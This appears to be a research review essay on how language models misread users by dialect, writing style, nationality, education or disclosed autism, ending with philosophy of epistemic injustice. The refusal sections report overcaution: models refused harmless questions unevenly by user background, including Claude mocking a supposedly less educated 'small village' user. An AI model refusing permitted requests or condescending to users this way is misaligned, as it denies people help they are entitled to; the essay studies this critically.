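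A model may know every word in an idiom and still miss its meaning. In Quebec, "attache ta tuque avec de la broche", literally "fasten your toque with wire", means "brace yourself". *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) tested 111 models on 4,633 Quebec expressions and 4,938 expressions from Metropolitan French, the standard French of France. For each expression, a model had to pick the right definition out of ten. Of the models, 73 did significantly better on the Metropolitan expressions, 10 did significantly better on the Quebec ones, and 28 showed no significant difference. Both sets are in French, so this comparison avoids the weakness of the Mainz study.

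Proprietary models, which companies offer only through their own services, chose the right definition for 83% of the Quebec expressions on average. Open-weight models averaged 35%, even with the weakest ones excluded. The gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers' hardware limited which open-weight models they could run, and the proprietary models may have been trained on the dictionaries and websites that the expressions came from. OpenAI models also wrote the incorrect answer choices, which may have made them easier for other OpenAI models to spot. Most of the strongest models still did somewhat worse on the Quebec expressions.

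Extra training in French didn't solve the problem. None of the eight French-specialized models was among the strongest, which Beauchemin and colleagues attribute to training text that came mainly from France or from machine translations of English. German dialects have a similar problem, according to Bui and colleagues, because people rarely write them down. As the urgency example showed, a model with little data from a group tends to fall back on what the majority means, so it would respond to the Quebec idiom with advice about hats.

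Beauchemin and colleagues also claim that standard French misleads models, because many scored below chance on Quebec French. But most of these models also scored close to chance on Metropolitan French, so they may simply have been weak in French. Some may have scored poorly because of the answer format, which required them to number the ten definitions from zero.

Losing meaning is especially serious in an emergency. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit to an American 911 centre that had begun to translate text messages automatically. The service advertised 55 languages, but its Arabic support was meant only for Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. When two of the visitors tried the service in their native languages,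 Arabic and Nepali, both had trouble.

Two people's attempts are too few to establish an error rate, and the centre's staff had no evaluation data from the supplier. The visit does show how such an error could go unnoticed, because the dispatcher sees both the original message and the translation but usually can't read the original, and the person asking for help never sees the translation.

### The same problem in two dialects

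In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tries to change only the dialect of a text while keeping its meaning fixed. Each text is paired with a version in another dialect. One version is in Standard American English and the other is usually in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which many Black Americans speak. One collection consists of AAVE tweets that people rewrote in standard English. For another, a rule-based program converted standard English passages into five dialects. A third, ReDial, contains 1,200 problems in maths, logic, planning and programming, each in both standard English and AAVE.

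If models do worse on the AAVE versions, that might be because the paired texts don't mean the same thing. Yang checked this with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to texts about similar things. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. The rule-made dialect texts scored above 0.98 against their standard versions and the tweets scored 0.92, while unrelated texts scored 0.41. The pairs are therefore not about entirely different things.

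A high similarity score doesn't show that the models in the later tests understood the dialect. The embedding model is separate and much smaller, and another model could misread a sentence that it matched correctly. Very similar texts can also differ in ways that matter. For example, a problem about three apples and one about four are nearly identical but have different answers. Yang also found that, inside the models that solved the ReDial problems, the AAVE versions resembled the originals more closely than other altered versions did, yet they caused the largest drop in accuracy.

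The embedding scores also suggest that dialect text generated by rules is too easy a test. The rule-generated texts stayed closer to standard English than any of the misspelled or translated versions that Yang compared them with. The tweets, which were written in real AAVE, were further from standard English than text with 5% of its letters replaced at random. Tweets differ from the other passages in more than dialect, so dialect may not explain all of the difference. But a program that changes grammar by rule can easily leave out vocabulary and spelling that real speakers use, and studies that rely on such programs may underestimate the problem.

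The reasoning test included GPT-5.5, a recent proprietary model from OpenAI. All eight models did worse on the AAVE problems, whether or not they reasoned step by step. The table gives the results with step-by-step reasoning, and its last column shows how much more often each model was wrong on the AAVE versions.

| Model | Correct in standard English | Correct in AAVE | Increase in wrong answers |
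|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 34% |
| Qwen, larger | 92.3% | 87.9% | 57% |
| Qwen, smaller | 81.1% | 79.6% | 8% |
| Llama, larger | 73.7% | 69.3% | 17% |
| Llama, smaller | 55.9% | 50.2% | 13% |
| Gemma, larger | 66.7% | 65.1% | 5% |
| Gemma, smaller | 63.9% | 59.7% | 12% |

Better models make fewer mistakes in both dialects, but the gap between the dialects isn't clearly smaller. For the three strongest models, switching to AAVE raises the number of mistakes by a third or more.

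Part of the gap may come from memorization. Models may have seen the standard versions in training, because they come from well-known public tests, while the AAVE versions are less widely available. Yang took some precautions, such as hiding the original names of the programming functions. A second version of each problem in reworded standard English would have been a better check, because it would show how much any rewording lowers accuracy. The study's closest comparison used typos, odd capitals and translations. Across nine smaller models, these changes lowered accuracy by between 0.04 and 1.23 percentage points, while AAVE lowered it by 3.09. Since translation also breaks up memorized wording, memorization probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

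A wrong answer still doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the problem or understood it and then reasoned badly, so the reasoning gap could come from either. Yang could have separated the two by asking each model to restate the problem before solving it. A wrong restatement would suggest that the model had misunderstood the problem, while a correct restatement followed by a wrong answer would suggest that it had understood but reasoned badly.

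### Where the gap comes from

Another possible cause is the tokenizer, a program that cuts text into common words and pieces of words before a model reads it. It might keep "building" whole but cut "buildin'" into three pieces. AAVE texts needed slightly more pieces, about 0.07 more per word.

To test whether this causes the gap, Yang made nine models read the ReDial problems one character at a time, so that both dialects were cut up in the same way. The accuracy gap grew in five models and shrank in four. This rules out the way the text is split at the moment of reading as the main cause. It doesn't clear the tokenizer altogether, because the models had learned the language from text split in the usual way. (The paper is inconsistent about one side result. Its introduction says that reading by character narrowed the difference in how predictable the models found the two dialects, while its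 results section says that it did not.)

Yang also found that a simple classifier could identify a question's dialect from the model's internal state just before the model answered. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time with normal reading and at least 86% with reading by character. So the model still has information about the user's dialect when it chooses an answer and could treat her differently because of it, though the test doesn't show that it does.

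Yang's boldest claim in the paper is that dialect versions of a problem are harder for models to learn from than unrelated texts in standard English. Each text a model trains on pushes its internal weights in some direction, called a gradient. Yang reasons that if only content mattered, the same problem in two dialects should push the weights in similar directions. The average similarity for such pairs was only 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated problems in standard English.

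The paper's control undermines this conclusion. Writing a standard text in alternating capitals lowered the similarity to 0.29, even though the capitals don't change the problem. Dropping 15% of the letters gave 0.36, almost the same as AAVE. Models train by predicting the next piece of text, so their gradients depend heavily on spelling and wording. The comparison shows that AAVE looks very different on the surface, but not how much a model can learn from it.

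A simpler measurement, how well the models predict text, is more convincing. All nine models predicted AAVE less well than standard English, and on average they gave the next piece of text about 57% as much probability in AAVE. We would expect this gap if their training data contained much less AAVE. But Yang trained no models, so the study doesn't show at which stage of training the gap appears or whether more dialect text would close it.

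### Prejudice without misunderstanding

A model could also learn from the reward model used in its training to treat dialect speakers worse. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reported that reward models are biased against African American language. Yang later found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models, each of which scored the same correct answer after a standard English version of a question and after an African American Vernacular English (AAVE) version. Five models gave significantly higher scores after the standard version, three gave higher scores after the AAVE version, and two showed no significant difference. Scores were higher after standard English for programming questions and after AAVE for logic and planning questions, though these differences were all small.

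These scores may matter less than they seem to. If a reward model took half a point off every answer to a question in AAVE, it would still rank those answers in the same order, and the chatbot would learn the same thing. To find out whether reward models teach chatbots to serve AAVE speakers worse, researchers would have to test whether they choose worse answers when the question is in AAVE.

Yang also had the reward models score single words as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than words found only in the standard texts, such as "calculate". This is weak evidence that the models score words higher for being AAVE, because "calculate" is an odd answer to that question in any dialect.

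A model can be prejudiced against a speaker even when it understands every word. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found that language models can be prejudiced against speakers of African American English without showing it openly. Dialect alone can trigger this prejudice, with no mention of race. Bui and colleagues point to a 2025 study in which models also discriminated against speakers of German dialects.

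A model that is biased against a speaker because of her dialect misreads her intentions only if that bias affects what it infers she wants. For example, it might assume that she would prefer a simpler answer.

### When a model copies the user's style

People who are still learning a language often use chatbots to write things they can't write well themselves. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied how these users' English affects the responses they get. They had a language model translate real requests that people had made to chatbots in Chinese into English, at skill levels from 1 to 4 in content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 versions. The researchers gave 5,000 of them to 34 open-weight models, and another model rated the responses from 1 to 5.

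One extra point on a single quality was associated with a response 0.04 to 0.14 points better, so moving from the bottom level to the top would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger gave responses about 0.21 points better. These differences are modest for any one request, but a learner who relies on a chatbot every day would encounter them repeatedly.

The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their responses, but they did tend to match the user's vocabulary and organization. Suppose someone with limited English asks for a cover letter. She probably wants a better letter than she could write herself, but the model may give her one in the same plain English as her request. If it takes her simple vocabulary as a sign of the style she wants, it has misread her. But it may just be continuing the style of her request, without inferring anything about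 what she wants. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but one way to test them would be to use plain words to ask for a formal letter.

Some of the weaker responses may not be the model's fault. To produce the lowest level of content, the researchers told the translating model to make the ideas vague or off-topic, so some of those requests may have lost information that any helper would need. People who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning. The result for mechanics is better evidence of a failure by the model, because a misspelled request usually still contains everything the writer meant to say. Mechanics also had one of the larger effects.

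The results for the other qualities are less stable. When the researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better organization made almost no difference and better grammar went with slightly worse responses. The ratings are also rough, since the model that gave them agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.55).

A machine also wrote all of the imperfect English. Real learners make mistakes that reflect their first language, and they may avoid topics they can't express. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their versions don't reproduce every such pattern. They also tested only the first response. A user may get what she wants by asking again, but she would still have to spend extra time that a fluent speaker wouldn't.

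### Patients who hedge

In medicine, a model may treat a patient's writing style as a sign of how much help she needs. A patient who writes "I think I might be having some chest pain, but I'm not sure" may be as ill as one who writes "I have chest pain". In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the style of patients' messages and tried to keep the medical facts the same. The messages came from 61 cancer cases and 147 posts on a Reddit forum for medical questions. They then used four models to recommend whether each patient should manage at home, visit a clinic, or receive a resource such as a lab test.

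The table shows how three of the changes affected advice about managing at home, in percentage-point differences from the original messages. The last column counts cases in which the model recommended less care than doctors did.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Advice moved towards less care | Errors from too little care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
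| Hedging | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that models became 7 to 9 percent more likely to suggest self-management. That figure appears to be how often the advice changed in either direction. The shift towards less care was smaller, and for typos it could be due to chance, although models more often made the mistake of recommending too little care.

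The largest effects come from the changes that are hardest to check. A simple program inserted the typos, so the facts stayed the same. But a small language model, Llama-3-8B, wrote the hedged and colourful versions and may have altered some facts. The colourful versions of the cancer messages were also about 15% longer than the originals, so they contained new material.

If the facts did survive, the models probably understood the symptoms but misjudged how serious they were, rather than deliberately giving the patient less than she needed. A model that takes hedging as a sign of a mild problem makes the same mistake the office assistant made about politeness, and it will do so systematically with patients who hedge out of habit or anxiety.

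In follow-up work that was still under review, the same researchers found that such changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians, according to MIT News. If the result holds up, the messages still contained the information a careful reader needed, and the models failed to use it.

The link to particular groups of patients is weaker. Gourabathina and colleagues chose hedged and colourful language partly because earlier research associates both with women's writing, but they didn't collect messages from women who write this way. After inserting extra spaces into the messages, they found about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Extra spaces have nothing to do with how women write, so something else must cause this gap, perhaps the way the models treat female patients when the text is messy. The study used GPT-4, Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med,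 all of which are now old. Newer models may handle hedged messages better, but GPT-5.5's results on AAVE are a reason to test them before assuming so.

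## Guessing a person's values from their group

Some users tell a chatbot where they live, how much schooling they have or that they are autistic, often because they hope for advice that suits them better. The chatbot can ignore this and assume they see things in the way most common in its training data. It can also make the opposite error and assume their background determines what they want.

Suppose two sisters in Delhi each ask a chatbot about a man their parents would like them to marry. The older sister trusts her parents to choose and wants help judging whether this man would suit her. The younger sister doesn't want an arranged marriage and wants help saying no. If the chatbot tells both of them to follow their hearts, it misreads the older sister, and if it tells both that a marriage joins two families, it misreads the younger one. Both errors are systematic, because a chatbot that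 ignores background will misread everyone who shares an uncommon outlook in the same way, and one that relies on background will do the same to everyone who is unlike the average member of their group.

### How little a group average says

Imagine a scale that measures how much weight people give to their families' wishes. Two groups of equal size have averages that lie 0.4 standard deviations apart. (The standard deviation measures how far people in each group typically are from its average. All the numbers in this example are invented.) If we set the standard deviation to 1, each group's average is 0.2 away from the overall average. The difference between the groups then adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the variance, which measures total variation, while differences within the groups add 1. Group membership therefore explains

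0.04 / (0.04 + 1) ≈ 4%

of the variation. The other 96% is variation among members of the same group.

The table shows how this changes when the groups are further apart, assuming that both follow a bell curve.

| Distance between averages | Variation that membership explains | Chance that a member of the higher group is above the overall average | Chance that a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower group |
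|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | 58% | 61% |
| 1 | 20% | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 50% | 84% | 92% |

Suppose a chatbot learned mostly from the lower group and assumes that group's average for everybody. Its guesses about the higher group will be 0.4 too low on average. Switching to the higher group's average for those people removes this shared error, but the typical error for an individual (the root mean square) only falls from 1.08 to 1, because most of it comes from differences within the group. The switch also makes the guesses worse for some people. If the younger sister belongs to the higher group but gives her family only as much weight as the lower group does on average, the chatbot's guess about her was exactly right before the switch and is 0.4 too high after it.

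A relevant remark from the user herself can help much more. If what she says correlates at 0.5 with her actual value, it explains 25% of the variation within her group and reduces the typical error to 0.87.

Group averages are more useful to someone who plans for many people. In the same example, 3.6% of the higher group and 1.4% of the lower group are more than two standard deviations above the overall average. A service for people who put family before nearly everything would therefore find most of its users in the higher group, even though knowing someone's group helps very little in predicting that person's values.

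### Advice for people in ten countries

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested whether chatbots assume a Western frame when they advise people outside the West. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each received ten personal dilemmas, including one about an arranged marriage and another about leaving a degree that the user's parents had chosen and borrowed money for. The requests came in different languages, and some named the user's country.

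Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant strongly collectivist advice, which puts family and community first, and 5 meant strongly individualist advice, which puts the user's own wishes first. Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with a benchmark for each country, based on the World Values Survey, a large international survey of attitudes to things like divorce, religion and authority.

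On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only exception, with advice 0.43 points more collectivist than its benchmark. The paper ranks India second, at 0.82, but its tables imply gaps of about 1.2 for both Russia and China.

The same tables imply that advice to Americans was also too individualist, by about 0.65 points, so the chatbots were not simply applying the average American's values to everybody. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the chatbots may have learned to give advice from self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts. Such texts could be more individualist than the country they come from. In advice about work, however, the chatbots were slightly more deferential than the benchmark about whether to contradict a manager.

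The chatbots did adjust their advice somewhat to the user's country. For requests in English, the advice averaged 4.23 for American users, who named no country, and 3.71 for users who named one of the other nine countries. The average for Indian users was 3.05, close to the middle of the scale. The language of the request mattered less. Compared with English, the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, while GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference.

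The size of the gaps is hard to trust. The survey measures opinions while the scoring models measure advice, and nothing shows that a 4 means the same on both scales. Some of the benchmarks are also implausible. They show Germans as more traditional than Nigerians about women's careers, and Americans as less accepting of divorce than Indians.

Japan's benchmark is exactly 5.00 for both divorce and religion. According to the paper, this means Japan's average was at the end of the survey's scale, but that could only happen if every respondent gave the most extreme answer. These two questions supply the benchmark for four of the ten dilemmas, so advice to Japanese users on those four could never be scored as too individualist. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the chatbots rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-oriented society. That may be right, but the benchmark could account for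 much of the result.

Nigeria's gap has a different weakness, because a third of the Nigerian requests were, by design, in English and named no country. The chatbots had no sign that these users were Nigerian. When users did name Nigeria, the average score fell from 4.17 to about 3.8, still far above the benchmark of about 2.

A single independent researcher conducted the study, and no person checked the scores. The two scoring models were given each user's country, and their scores agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58). I find the direction of the result more convincing than its size, because it was the same for all three chatbots. One of the scoring models also rated the advice at about 4.6 out of 5 for its emphasis on personal autonomy, a rating that doesn't depend on the survey.

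A better survey still wouldn't show what the person asking wants. In one dilemma, a woman's husband and both families expect her to leave her job, and she writes that she does not want to give up her career. India's benchmark for this dilemma is 1.00, the most collectivist score possible. To match it, a chatbot would have to tell her to do what her family expects, ignoring the only wish she has stated. This dilemma produced the largest gap of the ten, again 1.85 points.

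Most of the other dilemmas also come from someone who already doubts what their family or community expects, as the younger sister does. Chatbots that give such people advice more individualist than the national average may be reading them correctly. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the study measures how chatbots behave, not what users in these countries want. To find out whether the chatbots misread these users, researchers would have to ask them what they had hoped to get from the answer.

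### When the average itself is wrong

A chatbot that tries to allow for a user's country may be wrong about that country. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which the psychologist Mohammad Atari and colleagues asked language models how an average person from each of 48 countries would answer a survey on moral values. They compared the models' estimates with the answers of 90,802 people in those countries. The survey covered six areas of morality, including care for others, equality, respect for authority, and purity (sanctity and avoiding degradation).

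The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models underestimated concern for equality and purity in most countries, especially less Westernized ones. The pattern was the same when the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries and prompted the models in the local languages.

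Atari and colleagues compare averages with averages, so they avoid treating a national average as one user's values. Their main survey was online and probably reached people who were better educated and better connected than their neighbours. The OpenAI models they tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are now old. A model that estimates a country's values badly may also still respond well to someone who explains her own.

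The study matters most when a user says little about herself. In the two-group example, using the right group average reduced the typical error only slightly, and a wrong average can cancel even that gain. A chatbot that underestimates how much people in a user's country care about purity could misread her even if she is typical of that country.

### Advice to users who disclose autism

Autistic people sometimes mention their autism when they ask a chatbot for social advice. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, studied what difference this makes. For each of 12 common stereotypes about autistic people, such as that they are introverted or uninterested in romance, they prepared 120 dilemmas with two options each. In the original version of one, the user is tired after a long day and unsure whether to join her coworkers for drinks.

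Six language models chose between the options in each dilemma, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. The researchers also ran the dilemmas with a statement that the user had the stereotypical trait or its opposite, to check that the trait affected the advice. They collected about 345,000 choices in all. For four of the stereotypes, nearly all the models shifted their choices.

| Stereotype | What models advised more often after the user disclosed autism | Models with a significant shift |
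|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Declining a social invitation | 6 of 6 |
| Obsessive | Sticking with something familiar | 6 of 6 |
| Uninterested in romance | Staying home instead of going on a date | 5 of 6 |
| Dangerous | Avoiding a confrontation | 5 of 6 |

On average, the disclosure made the models about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the most, from advising this 15.5% of the time without the disclosure to 74.4% with it. The disclosure had little effect in dilemmas about honesty, meanness or low intelligence.

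Some shift is reasonable, because a user who mentions her autism presumably expects it to matter, and some autistic people do find after-work drinks exhausting. The forced choice may also exaggerate how much the models changed their view of the user. If a dilemma is evenly balanced, a slight change in judgement can switch the answer, whereas in an ordinary conversation a chatbot could discuss both options. Even so, a jump from 15.5% to 74.4% is large for requests that differed by only one word.

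It is less clear what the models inferred from the word "autistic". If they had simply treated it as meaning "introverted", disclosing autism should have had the most effect in the same dilemmas as stating introversion. This was partly true for Claude 3.5 Haiku on invitations (a correlation of 0.55) and for some models on sticking with the familiar. In the dilemmas about dating and confrontation, the two effects did not match well. Wohn and colleagues conclude that stereotypes explain only part of the change. The models may also have responded to a diagnosis with general caution, which wouldn't require any particular belief about what the user was like.

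The researchers then showed examples of the results to 11 autistic adults in the United States, who disagreed about them. One "really appreciated" the cautious advice because she didn't want anyone to push her into burnout. Another was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, while a third thought the same advice made some sense. A fourth said of the cautious answers, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some participants found the advice helpful in one situation and patronizing in another.

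Several participants judged the advice more kindly after reading the model's explanation. One had assumed the reasoning was condescending and was surprised that it was about the user's comfort. But models can make up their reasons, so these explanations are weak evidence that the advice was sound.

Most participants said they would still disclose their autism when asking for advice about relationships. Some preferred to describe relevant traits instead, such as being a logical person who struggles in social situations. A chatbot could also infer more about a user from her own traits than from a diagnosis she shares with millions of people.

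A sample of 11 people is too small to show how common each reaction is, and the researchers chose the examples. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may shift less. But the 11 people disagreed, so no single adjustment for autism would have suited them all.

### How ChatGPT portrays autistic people

*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) looked for the beliefs behind such advice. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play four students working on a group assignment. One of the students was autistic, and the others knew it. After each conversation, the researchers asked the simulated students how it had gone. They ran the simulation 120 times and gave each student the autistic role in a quarter of the runs.

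Non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58% of their conversations with an autistic partner and 43% of those with a non-autistic one. They said they had treated the autistic student differently because of autism 77% of the time. The autistic characters reported difficulties with non-autistic partners 76% of the time, yet they rated their treatment 9.2 out of 10 and hardly noticed being treated differently. So the model portrayed autistic people as struggling, needing help, and content with the help they got. Park and colleagues contrast this with Milton's double empathy problem.

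The wording of the questions probably influenced these answers. When the researchers asked non-autistic characters whether their partner's autism had caused them difficulties, the figure fell from 58% to 35%, perhaps because the model avoids blaming autism when a question names it. The same model also played all the characters, so the study shows how that model writes about autistic people, but not how it interprets a real autistic user.

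Knowing that a person is autistic sometimes improves a model's reading of them. *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (Haroon et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o on 300 two-line dialogues, revised by autistic advisers, in which one speaker was very direct or took something literally, as many autistic people do. In one, someone is thinking of taking up photography, and the other speaker replies that the first speaker's painting phase didn't last. Asked who needed to communicate better, the model usually criticized the direct or literal speaker and rarely the other one. When the researchers mentioned autism or neurodiversity, it said significantly more often that neither speaker needed to improve.

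Here the default frame caused misreadings, and information about the speaker's background partly corrected them. Not every criticism was a misreading, since some autistic people would also find the remark about painting unkind. But if a chatbot ignored all disclosures to avoid the stereotyped advice that Wohn and colleagues found, it would lose this correction.

### Refusing some users more than others

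Background can also affect whether a chatbot answers at all. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested three models by putting short biographies of invented or anonymized users before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers than when there was no biography.

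Only one of the models refused these users more often. The table gives the share of questions that each model declined to answer.

| Model | No biography | Less educated, non-native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |

When Claude refused less educated users, its language was condescending or mocking 44% of the time, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it declined to answer questions on topics including nuclear power, reproductive anatomy and the September 11 attacks. The questions came from standard tests, and Claude correctly answered some of them for other users.

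Claude may have suspected that some of these people had a harmful purpose, but it sometimes gave a different reason for refusing. Once, it told a user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". If that was the real reason, Claude misjudged what she could understand. It would also have misread her intention, because someone who asks a science question normally wants the answer, whatever she already knows.

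The test was artificial, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely introduce themselves before a multiple-choice question, and a language model wrote many of the biographies and exaggerated the users' traits in them. The models tested are also from 2024. However, chatbots that remember earlier conversations may now have similar information about a user without her repeating it.

### Suspicion or a reaction to a word

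A system misreads a user's intention if it refuses her request because it wrongly infers that she means harm. But it may refuse only because a word in her message resembles words from requests it learned to decline. She gets the same refusal in both cases. Explaining why she wants to know should correct a wrong guess about her purpose, but it may not change a refusal triggered by a word.

Claude's refusals to users from Iran and Russia are hard to explain by topic alone, since other users got answers. Claude may have inferred what such users wanted to do. Training may also have linked a country's name with a sensitive topic, so that the combination led to a refusal without any inference about the user. Researchers could test this by mentioning the country in a way unrelated to the user, for example as the place where a textbook was printed. If the refusals continued, suspicion of the user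 would be an unlikely cause.

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did something similar by assigning the identity to the model. They told 16 open-weight models to do harmless tasks while answering as a particular kind of person, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman. Averaged across models and tasks, refusals were most common for the Black persona (14.7%), followed by the White persona (12.3%), and much less common for the able-bodied persona (4.2%). This suggests that naming any race made refusal more likely. But that can't be the whole explanation, because models refused more often as a Muslim (8.3%) than as a Christian (5.6%), although both words name a religion.

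The task and the model mattered more than the persona. Models refused about 15% of requests to rate how offensive a text was, but only 1.4% of logic problems. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of requests, while the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused only 0.1%. Personas generally mattered less in more capable models, although Google's Gemma 2 models refused more than the first Gemma models. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research probably overestimated the effect of personas. The results for newer models are encouraging, but the test had no user with a stated identity, so they don't directly contradict the results for Claude.

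*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared users who state an identity with users whose dialect suggests one. The two models tested had to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender. Alibaba's Qwen 3 never refused. Google's Gemma 3 rarely refused openly but often failed to do the task, for instance by asking for the rest of the text. The table shows how often this happened, calculated from the study's counts of about 2,200 requests per type of user.

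| What the request revealed about the user | Evasive replies |
|---|---|
| Stated that he was Black | 29% |
| Stated that he was White or Singaporean (average of the two) | 19% |
| Wrote in African American Vernacular English, stated no identity | 5% |
| Wrote in standard English, stated no identity | 4% |
| Wrote in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, stated no identity | 1% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that writing in dialect makes Gemma less likely to refuse. The table supports this only for Singlish. Users of African American Vernacular English got about as many evasive replies as users of standard English who said nothing about themselves, so the main difference is whether users stated an identity. The identity statements also mentioned the user's job, which may have made the request look more like the start of a conversation than a sentence to complete.

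Only one word changed from one stated identity to another, so a general reaction to any stated identity can't explain why the results differed between them. Allowing for differences between the sentences, Black users were 7.5 percentage points more likely than White users to get no usable answer, and Singaporean users were 1.8 points less likely.

Gemma's requests for the rest of a text look more like confusion about the task than suspicion of the users, though. Of the 1,743 replies that failed to complete the sentence, only 38 were open refusals, and the largest share of those, 15, went to users who said they were White. Whatever the cause, Black users still have to ask again more often than White users.

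### Why bias tests overlook refusals

Many tests for bias would miss these disparities because researchers often discard refusals before scoring a model's answers. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examined what this step removes. The researchers asked three small models about situations such as renting a room to someone or helping them find housing, where the person was either American or North Korean and had one of various mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, and it did so unevenly.

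| Type of question | Refusals about North Koreans | Refusals about Americans |
|---|---|---|
| How the model would feel about a situation | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| What someone should do | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 |

The nationality was that of the person in the question, and the models had no information about the user. A refusal can therefore depend on nationality without the model inferring anything about the user. It may not reflect prejudice either. Kashif and colleagues point out that questions about North Koreans might trigger caution about international sanctions.

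The researchers next put the refusals back and scored them with seven measures of bias. Two look for words from a list, one is a program trained to recognize toxic comments, and four are language models acting as judges. None detected the difference in refusals. A polite refusal contains nothing offensive, so several measures rated it as unbiased. With one word list, adding the refusals lowered the ratio of bias against North Koreans to bias against Americans from 2.16 to 1.95, so the model appeared to treat North Koreans better even though it refused them more often.

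The other word list did show a larger disparity after the refusals went back in, but only because its software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was on the list of hurtful words. Removing "can" from the list made the effect disappear. Counting refusals was also error-prone. The researchers' original search missed twenty refusals about North Koreans because it did not recognize the curly apostrophe in them. Without a correction, the second row of the table would have shown almost no difference between the nationalities.

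A better judge wouldn't solve the problem if it still saw only one answer at a time, because it couldn't compare a refusal with the reply to the same question about someone else. Kashif and colleagues recommend that researchers report refusal rates for each group next to the scores for the remaining answers.

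## When a misreading wrongs the person misread

When an AI office assistant puts an urgent contract last, or a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user is worse off, but that alone doesn't mean anyone has wronged her. A power cut could have delayed the contract just as much without anyone owing her an apology. Philosophers have asked when a failure of communication between speaker and hearer is an injustice rather than bad luck. They mostly had human hearers in mind, and several of their answers require the hearer to be prejudiced, a description that is hard to apply to a machine.

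### Four injustices that speakers suffer

The current debate goes back to a 2007 book by the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who used the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers. One kind, testimonial injustice, occurs when a hearer gives a speaker too little credit because of a prejudice about her social identity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* retells Fricker's example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects that Ripley had a hand in her fiancé's disappearance, because Ripley has rings that her fiancé had said he would never take off. The fiancé's father dismisses this as female intuition. He hasn't misread her, since he understands her claim, but he doesn't believe it because she is a woman.

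Fricker's other kind is hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make an experience understood because their society has no concept for it. Her example is sexual harassment, which women had trouble describing to others, or even making clear sense of themselves, before the concept entered public discussion. It may be that no single hearer is at fault, because everyone lacks the concept.

The philosopher Quill Kukla described discursive injustice in *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice* (2014). It occurs when members of a disadvantaged group systematically can't perform a speech act they are entitled to perform, and their attempts become a different act that weakens their position. Kukla's example is Celia, who manages a factory floor where most of the workers are men. Her job authorises and requires her to give orders, and she words them as orders. But the workers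 aren't used to taking orders from a woman at work, and they treat her orders as requests. They often don't comply and offer no excuse, and when they do comply, they are annoyed that she isn't grateful.

Kukla holds that the workers' response actually makes Celia's words a request. An awkward consequence is that workers who ignored it did nothing wrong, because nobody has to grant a request. It seems simpler to say that Celia gave an order and the workers failed to treat it as one.

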